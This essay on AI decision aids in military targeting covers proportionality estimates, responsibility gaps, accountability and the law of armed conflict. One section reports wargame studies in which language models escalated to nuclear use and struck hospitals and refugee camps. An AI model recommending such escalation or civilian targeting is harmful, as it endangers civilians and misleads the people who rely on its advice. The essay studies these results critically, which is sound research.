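War also differs from a clinic in that researchers could check what happened to the patients in such studies, and the patients mostly weren't trying to fool the formula. But poor feedback and changing conditions damage human intuition too. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded together in 2009 that it deserves trust only where the environment is regular and the expert has had long practice with feedback. In interviews, 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers indicated that commanders rely partly on intuition for key planning decisions. Few of them can have seen enough comparable wars to train that intuition. A machine's bad forecast of whether the enemy will give up after a strike is therefore no reason to trust the commander's forecast,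 since both may deserve little confidence.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a factual mistake he made. In August 2009 he led a US Army Ranger platoon in a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision, because "AI computes; it does not judge."

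His story supports giving software a larger role in establishing facts. His better example of software's limits is a child crouching by a road, who may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. What the child is doing is a fact, but it depends on the child's intention, which soldiers infer from the surroundings and people's behaviour. Soldiers also get such inferences wrong, so only comparing their error rates with the software's could settle which should make them.

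### Fear, anger and revenge

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case that machines could behave better than soldiers. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire while a target is uncertain, and that it wouldn't act out of panic or revenge. He also thinks it could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the distortion that the Navy's investigators suspected on the Vincennes. Arkin claims only that robots could do better than people, not that they would be perfect, and he considers the human record poor. He cites a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten reported hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report doing so.

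Arkin was writing about autonomous weapons. Decision aids offer less protection from the effects of fear and anger, because they leave a frightened or angry person in charge. A defender of replacement can argue that the Vincennes crew's errors are why the person should be removed from the decision.

One objection is that emotions also restrain people. A soldier may hold fire out of pity, which a machine doesn't feel. In an essay for the European Leadership Network, James Johnson, a security researcher, finds the usual versions of this argument too simple. Drone pilots often form strong emotional bonds with the people they watch, and many suffer long-term mental health problems, even though critics expected drone warfare to turn killing into a video game. Distance and software don't remove emotion from war, and it is hard to say in advance whether the remaining emotions will save or endanger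 civilians.

The other objection is that a machine can apply settings that a vengeful person chose, even though it doesn't take revenge itself. If a commander lowers a threshold in anger the morning after a massacre, the software will apply the lower threshold to every name on the list, long after he has calmed down.

### Judging whether the harm is excessive

Armed forces already estimate civilian deaths by formula. In broad terms, American staffs multiply the floor area that a weapon will affect by the number of people they expect per unit of area at that hour, and then by the share they expect to be killed or hurt. Suppose the house next to the warehouse has 200 square metres of floor, the tables give two people per 100 square metres at night, and the weapon would kill half of those inside. The estimate is

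200 × (2/100) × 0.5 = 2 deaths.

If two displaced families have moved in and twelve people now sleep there, the same steps give six. The formula's result is therefore only as accurate as the count of people. It is still more consistent than a guess, and a machine can run it in less than a second.

A casualty estimate predicts how many civilians a strike is likely to kill. Armed forces also set a casualty cut-off, above which a higher rank must approve the strike. Some people see such estimates as evidence that machines could judge proportionality too, but neither the estimate nor the cut-off establishes that two deaths are acceptable or that six are excessive. Requiring approval from a higher rank may also add little scrutiny. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US defence secretary had to approve any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that year that commanders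 had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all had been approved.

A machine that judged whether civilian harm was excessive would need to weigh the neighbours' deaths against the destruction of the rockets, and there is no agreed scale for comparing them. Suppose one officer would accept up to three civilian deaths to destroy the rockets, while another would accept only one. If the estimate is two deaths, they reach opposite decisions even though they agree on every fact and forecast, and more data about the warehouse won't show which of them is right.

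People face the same difficulty. In 2000 a committee advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander were unlikely to give military advantage and civilian injury the same relative values, but that reasonable commanders would agree in many clear cases. *Unreliable Protection* (2020), by Daniel Statman and colleagues, reports that when military officers and academic experts were asked about hypothetical strikes, answers varied widely in both groups. If human judgements of proportionality vary this much, a defender of machines can fairly ask what standard of human judgement the machines would be replacing.

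Developers could train a model on such expert answers. It would probably learn that nobody may destroy an apartment block full of people to hit one truck, and in disputed cases it could report how much the experts disagreed. But it would also imitate the faults in their judgements. If the experts were too lenient, the model would be too lenient every time, and its consistency may make the standard look more objective than it is.

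A more limited aid could veto clearly excessive requests and leave every approval to a person. Arkin proposed something similar for robots, an "ethical governor", which is software that would block a robot's weapon if firing would break its rules. If the aid wrongly blocked the warehouse strike, the commander would lose time or a target, whereas a wrong approval could kill a family. But officers might start to treat anything the veto let through as lawful.

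In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser doubt that rules can capture moral judgement. They argue that no finite list of principles will give the right answer in every case, because there will always be further exceptions that people recognise only when they meet them. For example, "Do not strike if children are present" seems right until a missile launcher with children nearby is about to fire at a school.

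This objection was stronger when programmers wrote the rules by hand. A language model learns from examples and can often produce a sensible answer for a case that nobody foresaw. It therefore doesn't need a fixed list of rules, but nobody can read the principle it has learned or be sure that it will apply the same one tomorrow. Greipl adds in her Lieber Institute essay that software works with probabilities, while law requires reasoning about what people ought to do. She fears that officers will slip from one to the other without noticing. But she also criticises the law's usual picture of the decision-maker as a perfectly rational person without emotions or bias, a picture that a machine would seem to fit better than a human does.

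### Giving the order

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's other argument would apply even to a machine that always gave the right answer. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who kills only lawful targets but doesn't regard anybody's suffering as a reason to hold back. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war. The philosophers think this is because killing in war should be done for the right reasons, and that a machine has no moral reasons at all.

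The obvious objection is that a family living next door to a target has little reason to prefer a decent officer to a machine that would make fewer mistakes. The argument can still count as one consideration against replacing human judgement, but it would take a great deal of moral unease to outweigh the death of even one more child.

The argument leads to a different conclusion for decision aids, because a person gives the order and can have reasons for it. Whether she has them depends on what she accepts from the aid. If she accepts only its label for the tubes, she is like a doctor who relies on a blood test, and she can still weigh the deaths herself. If she also accepts its assessment that the deaths are acceptable, she can explain why she trusts the aid but not why it is permissible to kill the family. Many philosophers find deference on moral questions more troubling than deference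 on factual ones. Defenders of moral deference answer that a person who knows her moral judgement is poor may be right to rely on better judgement.

Others base their case on practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the trained ability to see what matters in a particular case and act on it. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system showed five American nuclear missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

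Petrov's case shows what a person can add, but it is poor evidence of how often people do. On the Vincennes, the crew were wrong about the altitude even though the machine was right. The argument from practical wisdom describes what a good commander would do, but the approver on duty may be inexperienced, exhausted or cruel. The argument therefore supports selecting and training commanders well more clearly than it supports giving every decision to whoever is in command.

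A machine can start an attack, but whoever orders one also commits to watching what happens and stopping if a child walks into view. A person can also answer for the order later, which is a separate reason to leave it to a person. Neither reason requires that person to establish the facts or make the forecasts. If software does those tasks better, insisting on human judgement for them will lead to more deaths.

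### Aids that question the commander

An aid can also help without recommending anything. In 2024 Toni Erskine and Steven Miller drew attention to AI in decisions about whether to go to war, where leaders weigh reasons as well as targets. A middle proposal in this debate is that an aid should test the commander's reasoning and leave the decision to her. In the warehouse case, her page would replace the recommended strike and the score of 0.9 with questions about how old the latest report on the building is, what else the tubes could be, who sleeps next door, and what she would lose by waiting until morning.

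Several writers have suggested similar aids. Ramos's software would flag contradictions between reports. Greipl mentions research into aids that help people notice and manage their emotions during a decision. Johnson (2026), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, wants aids to support human decisions without replacing them. He would combine attention to a decision-maker's character with fixed moral limits and a concern for consequences. He also calls for compulsory override mechanisms and context-specific training. In his earlier European Leadership Network essay, he asked which moral code people should build into a machine. An aid that only asks questions still faces this problem, but it depends less on the answer, because it doesn't need to decide how much the neighbours' deaths matter before pointing out that nobody has counted them.

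Civilian experiments give the idea some support. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Valdemar Danry and colleagues asked 204 people to spot faulty reasoning in short statements. People did better when an AI system turned its explanation into a question than when it told them what was wrong. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before accepting advice, for example by making them decide first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them least. An armed force that buys the software its officers prefer may therefore get software that does the least to make them question its advice.

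Questions can also mislead. An aid that always asks about the house next door may draw attention away from the school across the street. If it asks the same questions about every target, staff will soon paste in the same answers. It could ask questions only when the evidence conflicts, but then officers may take the absence of a question as confirmation, as staff reportedly did with Maven before the Minab strike. Answering questions also takes time, which the staff in Gaza reportedly didn't have.

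### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have put language models into invented crises to see what they decide or recommend. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) found that all five models they tested escalated, in rare cases to nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but the study set the pattern for later research.

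In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Models fired tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

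The program also imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more violent one, which happened in 86 percent of the games. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs wrongly presents these accidents as choices the models made against their own reasoning. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from such accidents. Payne includes these two in his count of all-out wars, so his count of tactical nuclear use may include some accidents too.

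GPT-5.2 changed most between scenarios. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne used different scenarios for the two conditions, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the story. Still, a staff that had tested this model only without a deadline would have misjudged how it behaves under one.

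Critics have asked how much of the models' behaviour the game itself caused. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) points out that the scenarios were extreme and that Payne didn't use the companies' top models. Some of the instructions also encouraged the use of force. One included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which a model cited as a reason to press its advantage.

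League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a border dispute between two nuclear powers and got a very different result from Payne's. When the AI players set their own goals, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received additional tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. This suggests that the objective may matter more than any general tendency of the model to escalate. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and League and Dawson say they don't know which difference from Payne's game was responsible.

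Small changes to the instructions can also reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had one small model, Mistral-7B, play eight nations over 14 simulated days, with ten runs for each condition. They scored a peace move as −2 and a nuclear attack as 60. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted lowered the average score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Reducing the randomness of its output lowered the score by up to 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

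Their result shows that users can influence a model's advice, which is useful, but not that the advice improved, because the study didn't measure whether the nations achieved their other aims. A nation that gave in to every demand could have scored very well. If adding fewer than 50 words can halve the score, whoever writes those words is answering part of the evaluative question for the commander.

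In the largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for recommendations instead of running a game. They wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to eight models five times, which gave 380,560 responses. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2. In scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of responses, depending on the model. No model recommended actual use in 2 percent or more.

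This looks irreconcilable with Payne's 95 percent, but he counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games had about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, the share of games with at least one would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47, or 47 percent.

The difference in counting therefore explains much of the gap. The rest could come from the models, the scenarios or how rivals react to each other over many turns.

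The models' inconsistency is more worrying for a staff that wants advice. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent of those prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time, but order had only a small effect. An officer who asked once would get one confident paragraph and no sign that the next run might contradict it. Consistency alone isn't enough, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

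*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) comes closest to the warehouse case because it studies the choice of targets. Drinkall ran 90 simulations of 14 turns each, 30 with each of three models. At least one strike on a purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, occurred in about 17 percent of the runs with Gemini 2.5, a third of those with GPT-4o and 67 percent of those with LLaMA 3.1. The average expected deaths from a strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

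In Drinkall's figures, LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run over 30 runs, or about 104 in total. These all fell in 20 runs, at about five per affected run. Gemini's 27 strikes fell in five runs, which is also about five each. So the models differed mostly in how many runs included civilian strikes, and much less in the number of strikes in those runs. The menu named the targets plainly, so the models failed at evaluating the options, not at telling a camp from a barracks. However, half of the 30 actions on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall accepts may have encouraged violence. Developers have also since replaced all three models.

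None of these experiments shows that a model would do worse than a commander, because Payne, Drinkall, and Jensen and colleagues had no people answer the same scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in 2024 and found the models more aggressive in a US–China crisis, but those models are now old. Payne's and Drinkall's games also made the model a leader, while an aid advises one. A human approver might reject the refugee camp at once or accept it on a bad day, and a game without an approver can't measure how likely either is. Armed forces also add their own instructions, documents and tools to a model, any of which could change its answers.

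Tong Zhao of Princeton, whom Jacobs quotes, suspects that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. The games can't confirm this, since nothing was at stake. People who play wargames also know that nobody will die, and they too may be bolder than in a real crisis.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that open-ended wargames are useful for finding a model's failures but can't show that it is safe. He wants an auditable safety case, a documented argument that others can check, before any wargame that uses language models informs planning or a crisis response. Simple arithmetic supports him. If a model chose no civilian targets in 30 runs, its true failure rate could still be almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that it fails in fewer than one run in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, and the result would hold only for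 crises like the ones in the test.

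## Who is responsible for a decision made with an aid

A person who gives an order can answer for it, but someone who follows an aid's advice and approves a wrong strike does not always deserve blame.

Philosophers have traditionally set two conditions for blaming someone, both going back to Aristotle. The person must have had control over what she did, so that she could have acted differently. She must also have known what she was doing, or have been able to find out. Ignorance is no excuse if it is her own fault, as when a doctor prescribes penicillin without asking about allergies.

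The approver in the warehouse case had control in the sense that nobody would have fired without her consent. If the tubes were water pipes, she did not know that. Whether her ignorance excuses her depends on what she could have found out in the time she had and what would have happened if she had refused.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that nobody may meet these conditions when a machine learns. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what to expect, so she is responsible for the results if it works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. If a candle burns down a house, the candle's owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. A lift that keeps learning from the traffic in its building fits neither rule. It might leave an executive waiting for half an hour, making him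 miss an important meeting, even though the manufacturer couldn't have predicted this and the operator did nothing wrong.

Matthias called this a responsibility gap, meaning that someone ought to answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible. He thought society would have to either accept such gaps or give up learning machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

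Many military classifiers don't learn while in use, because their developers train them and then fix their settings. A staff can test one before relying on it, so they know more than the lift's operator did. But they still can't predict how it will label an image unlike any in the test, so part of Matthias's problem remains.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the argument to autonomous weapons. He imagined an aircraft that chooses, for its own reasons, to bomb soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that the more the choice was the machine's, the less fair it is to blame the designers or the officer who sent it, and that nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

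Sparrow sees this as a reason not to use such weapons at all. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin", and their relatives never learn who killed them or why. He accepts that wars will include accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

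### Whether the argument applies to aids

Sparrow wrote that requiring a person to approve each use of lethal force would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. He expected the requirement to disappear eventually, because the same pressure for speed that leads armed forces to buy such machines would lead them to remove the person. With decision aids, the requirement can remain while approval becomes more of a formality. Nicholas Carroll points out in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, that keeping a person in the process preserves a formal line of accountability even if that person exercises little real oversight.

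Sparrow's warning about autonomous weapons would then apply to her as well. He says we could insist on holding the officer responsible, but that would sometimes mean blaming officers for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so an armed force can have people check some kinds of result and still save a lot of work. Nobody could watch millions of hours of drone footage, but an analyst can examine the few seconds in which the software marked a truck. Matthias overlooked this when he rejected human checking in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer. He wrote that if an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine.

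The footnote is more convincing for tasks where a proper check takes as long as the original work. Software that flags a man as a member of an armed group because of his phone contacts saves little time if an analyst has to investigate him from scratch. The gap argument therefore applies most strongly to aids that infer who people are, because staff have the most to gain by skipping the check, and the approver is then least likely to know whether the aid is right.

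### How long a check takes

An approver's control and knowledge also depend on how much time she has. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one person who approved them all would have

86,400 seconds / 1,000 = 86.4 seconds

for each, without sleeping. If every target needed a 30-minute check, the checks would take 500 hours. That is the work of about 21 people for 24 hours without a break, or 63 people who each work one eight-hour shift.

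This is an illustration, not a reconstruction of what happened. Staffs prepare parts of such lists long beforehand, and one check may cover several targets on the same base. But some checks would take longer than 30 minutes, for example if analysts had to wait for a new satellite image.

Still, 63 people are not many for a force that can attack 1,000 targets in a day. In the army exercise, about 20 people with Maven matched a cell of more than 2,000, which suggests that the software could free far more staff than 63. If there is no time to check, it will often be because somebody decided not to assign enough people or chose an early deadline.

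Adding reviewers doesn't give the commander more time, however. If she has to approve all 1,000 targets, she must rely on what the reviewers tell her. Commanders have always had to rely on their staff, and relying on reviewers can be reasonable if they use independent evidence and have the authority to stop a strike.

The war in Ukraine shows that the volume of targets can stay high after the first day of a war. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*, and people still validate the targets. At that rate, a new one appears every 50 seconds, and checking each for 30 minutes would take 6,000 hours a week, or 150 people working 40 hours each. Many need much less time, because a tank in a field that civilians have left is easier to verify than a warehouse in a town. But staff can save time on the tanks only if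 they can tell which cases are difficult.

Someone who has no time to check a recommendation before approving it can still refuse. "You can say no" is the closing reminder of an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site. The article describes a commander with 90 seconds to decide on a target recommended by a coalition partner's software. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander neither built nor reviewed the software, and Australia has published no standard for this situation.

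Haste usually reduces what an approver knows about a strike more than it reduces her control over it. If she approves anyway, she is responsible for approving a strike without knowing enough about it. This is hard to excuse if the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, and much easier to excuse if soldiers under fire need help within minutes. Her superiors also bear more of the blame if they have punished refusal, for instance by replacing officers who approve too few targets.

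### The testimony to Congress

In September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a congressional hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, according to Military Times. She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

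A record of an approval proves only that somebody gave it. To demonstrate control, an armed force would also need to show what the approver saw, how much time they had to decide and whether they could get more evidence. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the commission that faster targeting makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

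The commission opened the hearing with a story from Iraq. In 2004 an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men in Kirkuk firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. One good decision doesn't show that soldiers usually judge such situations correctly, but Ellison had control over the decision and a way to find out more before making it. An approver looking at a label and a score may have control but no way to find out more.

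### Four kinds of gap

So far, "responsible" has mostly meant "deserving blame". *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias and Sparrow focused too much on this meaning. It distinguishes four gaps, which have different causes and can occur separately.

A culpability gap exists when people have done something wrong but each has a legitimate excuse. In the warehouse case, the developer may have tested the classifier on all the data he could get, the analyst may have followed the rule for accepting its labels, and the approver may have read everything she received. Such gaps existed before AI, and political theorists call their cause "the problem of many hands". In August 2021, for example, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general found mistakes but no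 violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. AI adds more contributors to a decision and another excuse, that nobody could have known what the software would do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who expect to escape blame will take less care.

Moral accountability is a person's ability to explain her reasons to others, whether or not they blame her for anything. Suppose the pilot asks the approver why she thought the tubes were rockets, and she can say only that the software gave them a score of 0.9. The score may be good evidence, but she can't explain what it is evidence of, so she has a moral accountability gap even if the tubes were rockets.

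Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain their conduct to a body that can question and judge them. AI can shift decisions from officials to engineers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and rarely have to testify. For example, legislators might ask a general why so many people were on a target list, when the reason was a default threshold that a contractor's engineer had set.

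The witnesses before the Lantos Commission described several obstacles to public accountability that have little to do with how AI works. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers instead of governments. Klasing wanted the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties to include whether AI was involved, which the law doesn't specifically require. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked how much, if at all, the Pentagon checks the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm and had stopped funding a platform for managing data about it.

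Active responsibility is the duty to prevent future harm. People may fail in this duty because they don't realise what it is, as may have happened when Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated records. They may also know their duty but be unable to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know that they must use a new AI-based weapon lawfully, but use it unlawfully because they have had too little technical training or can't resist pressure from their superiors.

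*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, one concerning knowledge and the other control. Separating the problems makes it easier to see what a remedy can achieve. For example, software that logs which records an approver opened would help an inquiry find out what she knew, but it would not give her more time to read them.

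In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter for a US military education centre, Filler similarly distinguishes traceability from accountability. Traceability means investigators can reconstruct how a system reached its output, while accountability means a person has to answer for the result. Filler thinks AI can improve traceability, because human decisions under stress are opaque too and software can record the information it used. The Vincennes case supports him, since the Aegis recordings exposed errors in the crew's memories. But the military ethicist Joseph Chapa told the Lantos Commission that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex AI system produced a recommendation. A log of inputs and outputs may therefore show what the approver saw but not why the software made that recommendation.

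### Feeling less responsible, and taking the blame for others

A person who is clearly responsible for a decision may not feel responsible. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that an aid can create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance between people and the harm they cause. She thought the effect would be stronger if users saw the software as a legitimate authority. The approver in the warehouse case might feel that she had only confirmed a computer's finding, although she had ordered people's deaths.

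Filler calls a related process a "moral car wash". Scores and validation steps let leaders experience violence as authorised by a technical process, so they feel clean afterwards. Work on a strike is also split into small tasks, such as entering data or confirming a score, and each person can think of herself as a technician.

Officers may plausibly feel less responsible when they use an aid, but neither Cummings nor Filler measures how much less. Crews and staffs also divided the work of killing long before AI. Feeling less responsible doesn't reduce a person's responsibility. The practical danger is that they may check less before making a decision.

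Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors, but a light on their panel had misled them because it showed only that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, not that the valve had closed.

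A later case shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. But Uber's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the company had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but blaming her alone would leave out the people who built a system that depended on one person paying attention during a monotonous task.

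An approver in a headquarters could experience both effects. She may feel less responsible when she signs, because software and several colleagues have already endorsed the target, and then find after the strike that an inquiry looks only at her signature. Filler also warns that senior leaders may claim to have lacked knowledge, control or evidence, and that such claims concentrate accountability on people lower down.

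### Whether those who choose the aid can answer for it

Sceptics reply that there is no real gap in responsibility, because people decide both to field an aid and to act on its advice. Filler holds that "responsibility follows authority". He argues that a rifle, like an aid, has no intentions, and nobody thinks this leaves a gap. In his view, trusting an algorithm without questioning it is ethically the same as ordering fire on an unverified report.

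Filler compares the commander with a ship's captain, who answers for a collision even if she was asleep, because she should have built a crew that could manage without her. In 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship while its captain, Bryce Benson, was in his cabin, and seven sailors died. The Navy relieved him of command and later censured him, although it dropped the criminal charges. An armed force can hold a commander professionally responsible without proving that he committed a crime.

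In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke also answers Sparrow by pointing to the chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among many people. Filler holds developers responsible for the flaws they could foresee, operators for using the system sensibly in its context, commanders for authorising its use, and states for the laws and institutions around it.

This reply works well if the person in charge knew the risk. The staff who used Lavender reportedly knew that about one name in ten was wrong. A commander who approves a list of 37,000 names at that error rate knows that it contains thousands of mistakes, even though he can't say which ones, so he meets both conditions for blame. The reply also works if nobody tested the aid, or if the force kept relying on old test results after a vendor replaced the aid's model, because in both cases somebody failed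 to find out what they should have known.

Blame is harder to assign when everyone took reasonable care. Suppose analysts working alone would misidentify 30 targets in 1,000, and good tests show that an aid would reduce this to 10. A commander who uses the aid prevents 20 wrong strikes, but the families of the people killed in the other 10 still want to know who is responsible. She can answer for and defend her decision to use the aid, but it doesn't follow that she or anyone else deserves blame for those 10 strikes. Refusing the aid wouldn't have freed her from moral responsibility either, as Filler says of commanders who reject a more precise tool because the familiar one feels morally safer.

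The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that society can tolerate such cases, in which no one is to blame, if the risk to each person is as low as technology allows. They compare these cases to the collapse of a bridge whose builders took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable but object that the comparison assumes what is in dispute. Engineers have established standards of care for bridges, and it is still unclear whether anyone can set comparable standards for AI. The two situations also differ morally, because people who cross a bridge benefit from it, while the family next to the warehouse gets no benefit from the software that picks targets.

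Someone can owe a victim's family an answer even when nobody is to blame. Nyholm and Lang, writing about medical aids whose workings doctors can't inspect, propose that the people involved voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms they aren't strictly to blame for. A commander could similarly explain what happened, apologise, see that the relatives receive compensation and correct the fault. These actions would give the relatives much of what Sparrow says they are owed, but merely saying that he takes responsibility would mean little.

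Filler's principle also limits how much blame the approver can fairly bear. An officer might be able to refuse a strike but not to delay it, order new images or see the test results. If responsibility follows authority, she is responsible for a bad refusal or approval, but less responsible for the conditions in which she had to choose, because those who set them had more authority. The sceptics can therefore find someone to answer for most wrong strikes, but often it won't be the person who approved them.

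### What the law requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. The Protocol also requires them, when in doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house or a school has no military use.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, which include military needs. A staff that relies on an aid's label without checking it hasn't fulfilled the duty if a check was feasible. Aids may also make the duty more demanding, because a staff has less excuse for not comparing a new satellite image with an old one once software can do it in seconds.

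In July 2026 three members of the US House introduced a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would stop one program from simply confirming another. But it might not have saved the school in Minab, because an old database entry written by people could count as a non-AI source. The source also needs to be current and independent.

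States have accepted different treaties:

| State | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No |
| Israel | No | No |
| Iran | No | No |
| Russia | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No |
| Ukraine | Yes | Yes, since 2025 |
| Australia, Poland, United Kingdom | Yes | Yes |

States outside the Protocol are still bound by the 1949 Geneva Conventions and by customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them legally binding. Customary law includes the duties of distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions. The United States accepts these duties in general but disputes some of the Protocol's details.

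The Protocol also requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare (Article 36). Lawyers disagree about whether this rule covers decision aids. The Cove raises the question of whether a force must repeat the review each time somebody updates, retrains or replaces the model. If not, commanders may rely on a review of software they no longer use.

### Commanders and criminal guilt

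In law, command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for crimes by her subordinates that she failed to prevent or punish, even if she didn't order them. Under the Protocol, she is liable if she had information that should have led her to conclude that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and she didn't take all feasible steps to stop it. The Rome Statute covers military commanders who knew or "should have known" about the crimes.

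Command responsibility requires a subordinate who committed a crime, which limits its use for strikes that an aid recommended. Software can't commit a crime, and an analyst who honestly believes a wrong label usually hasn't committed one either. The doctrine would be more useful if, for example, officers repeatedly approved strikes on people they knew were probably civilians, and their commander ignored reports about it.

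A person who orders an unlawful attack can be directly guilty, but this is also difficult to prove. The Rome Statute requires that she intended to attack civilians, or knew that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. Someone who approved an attack believing the pipes were rockets did not intend to attack civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a lower standard in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, accepting recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. By that standard, an officer who signed a target list she knew was unreliable might be guilty, but one who was merely careless would not be.

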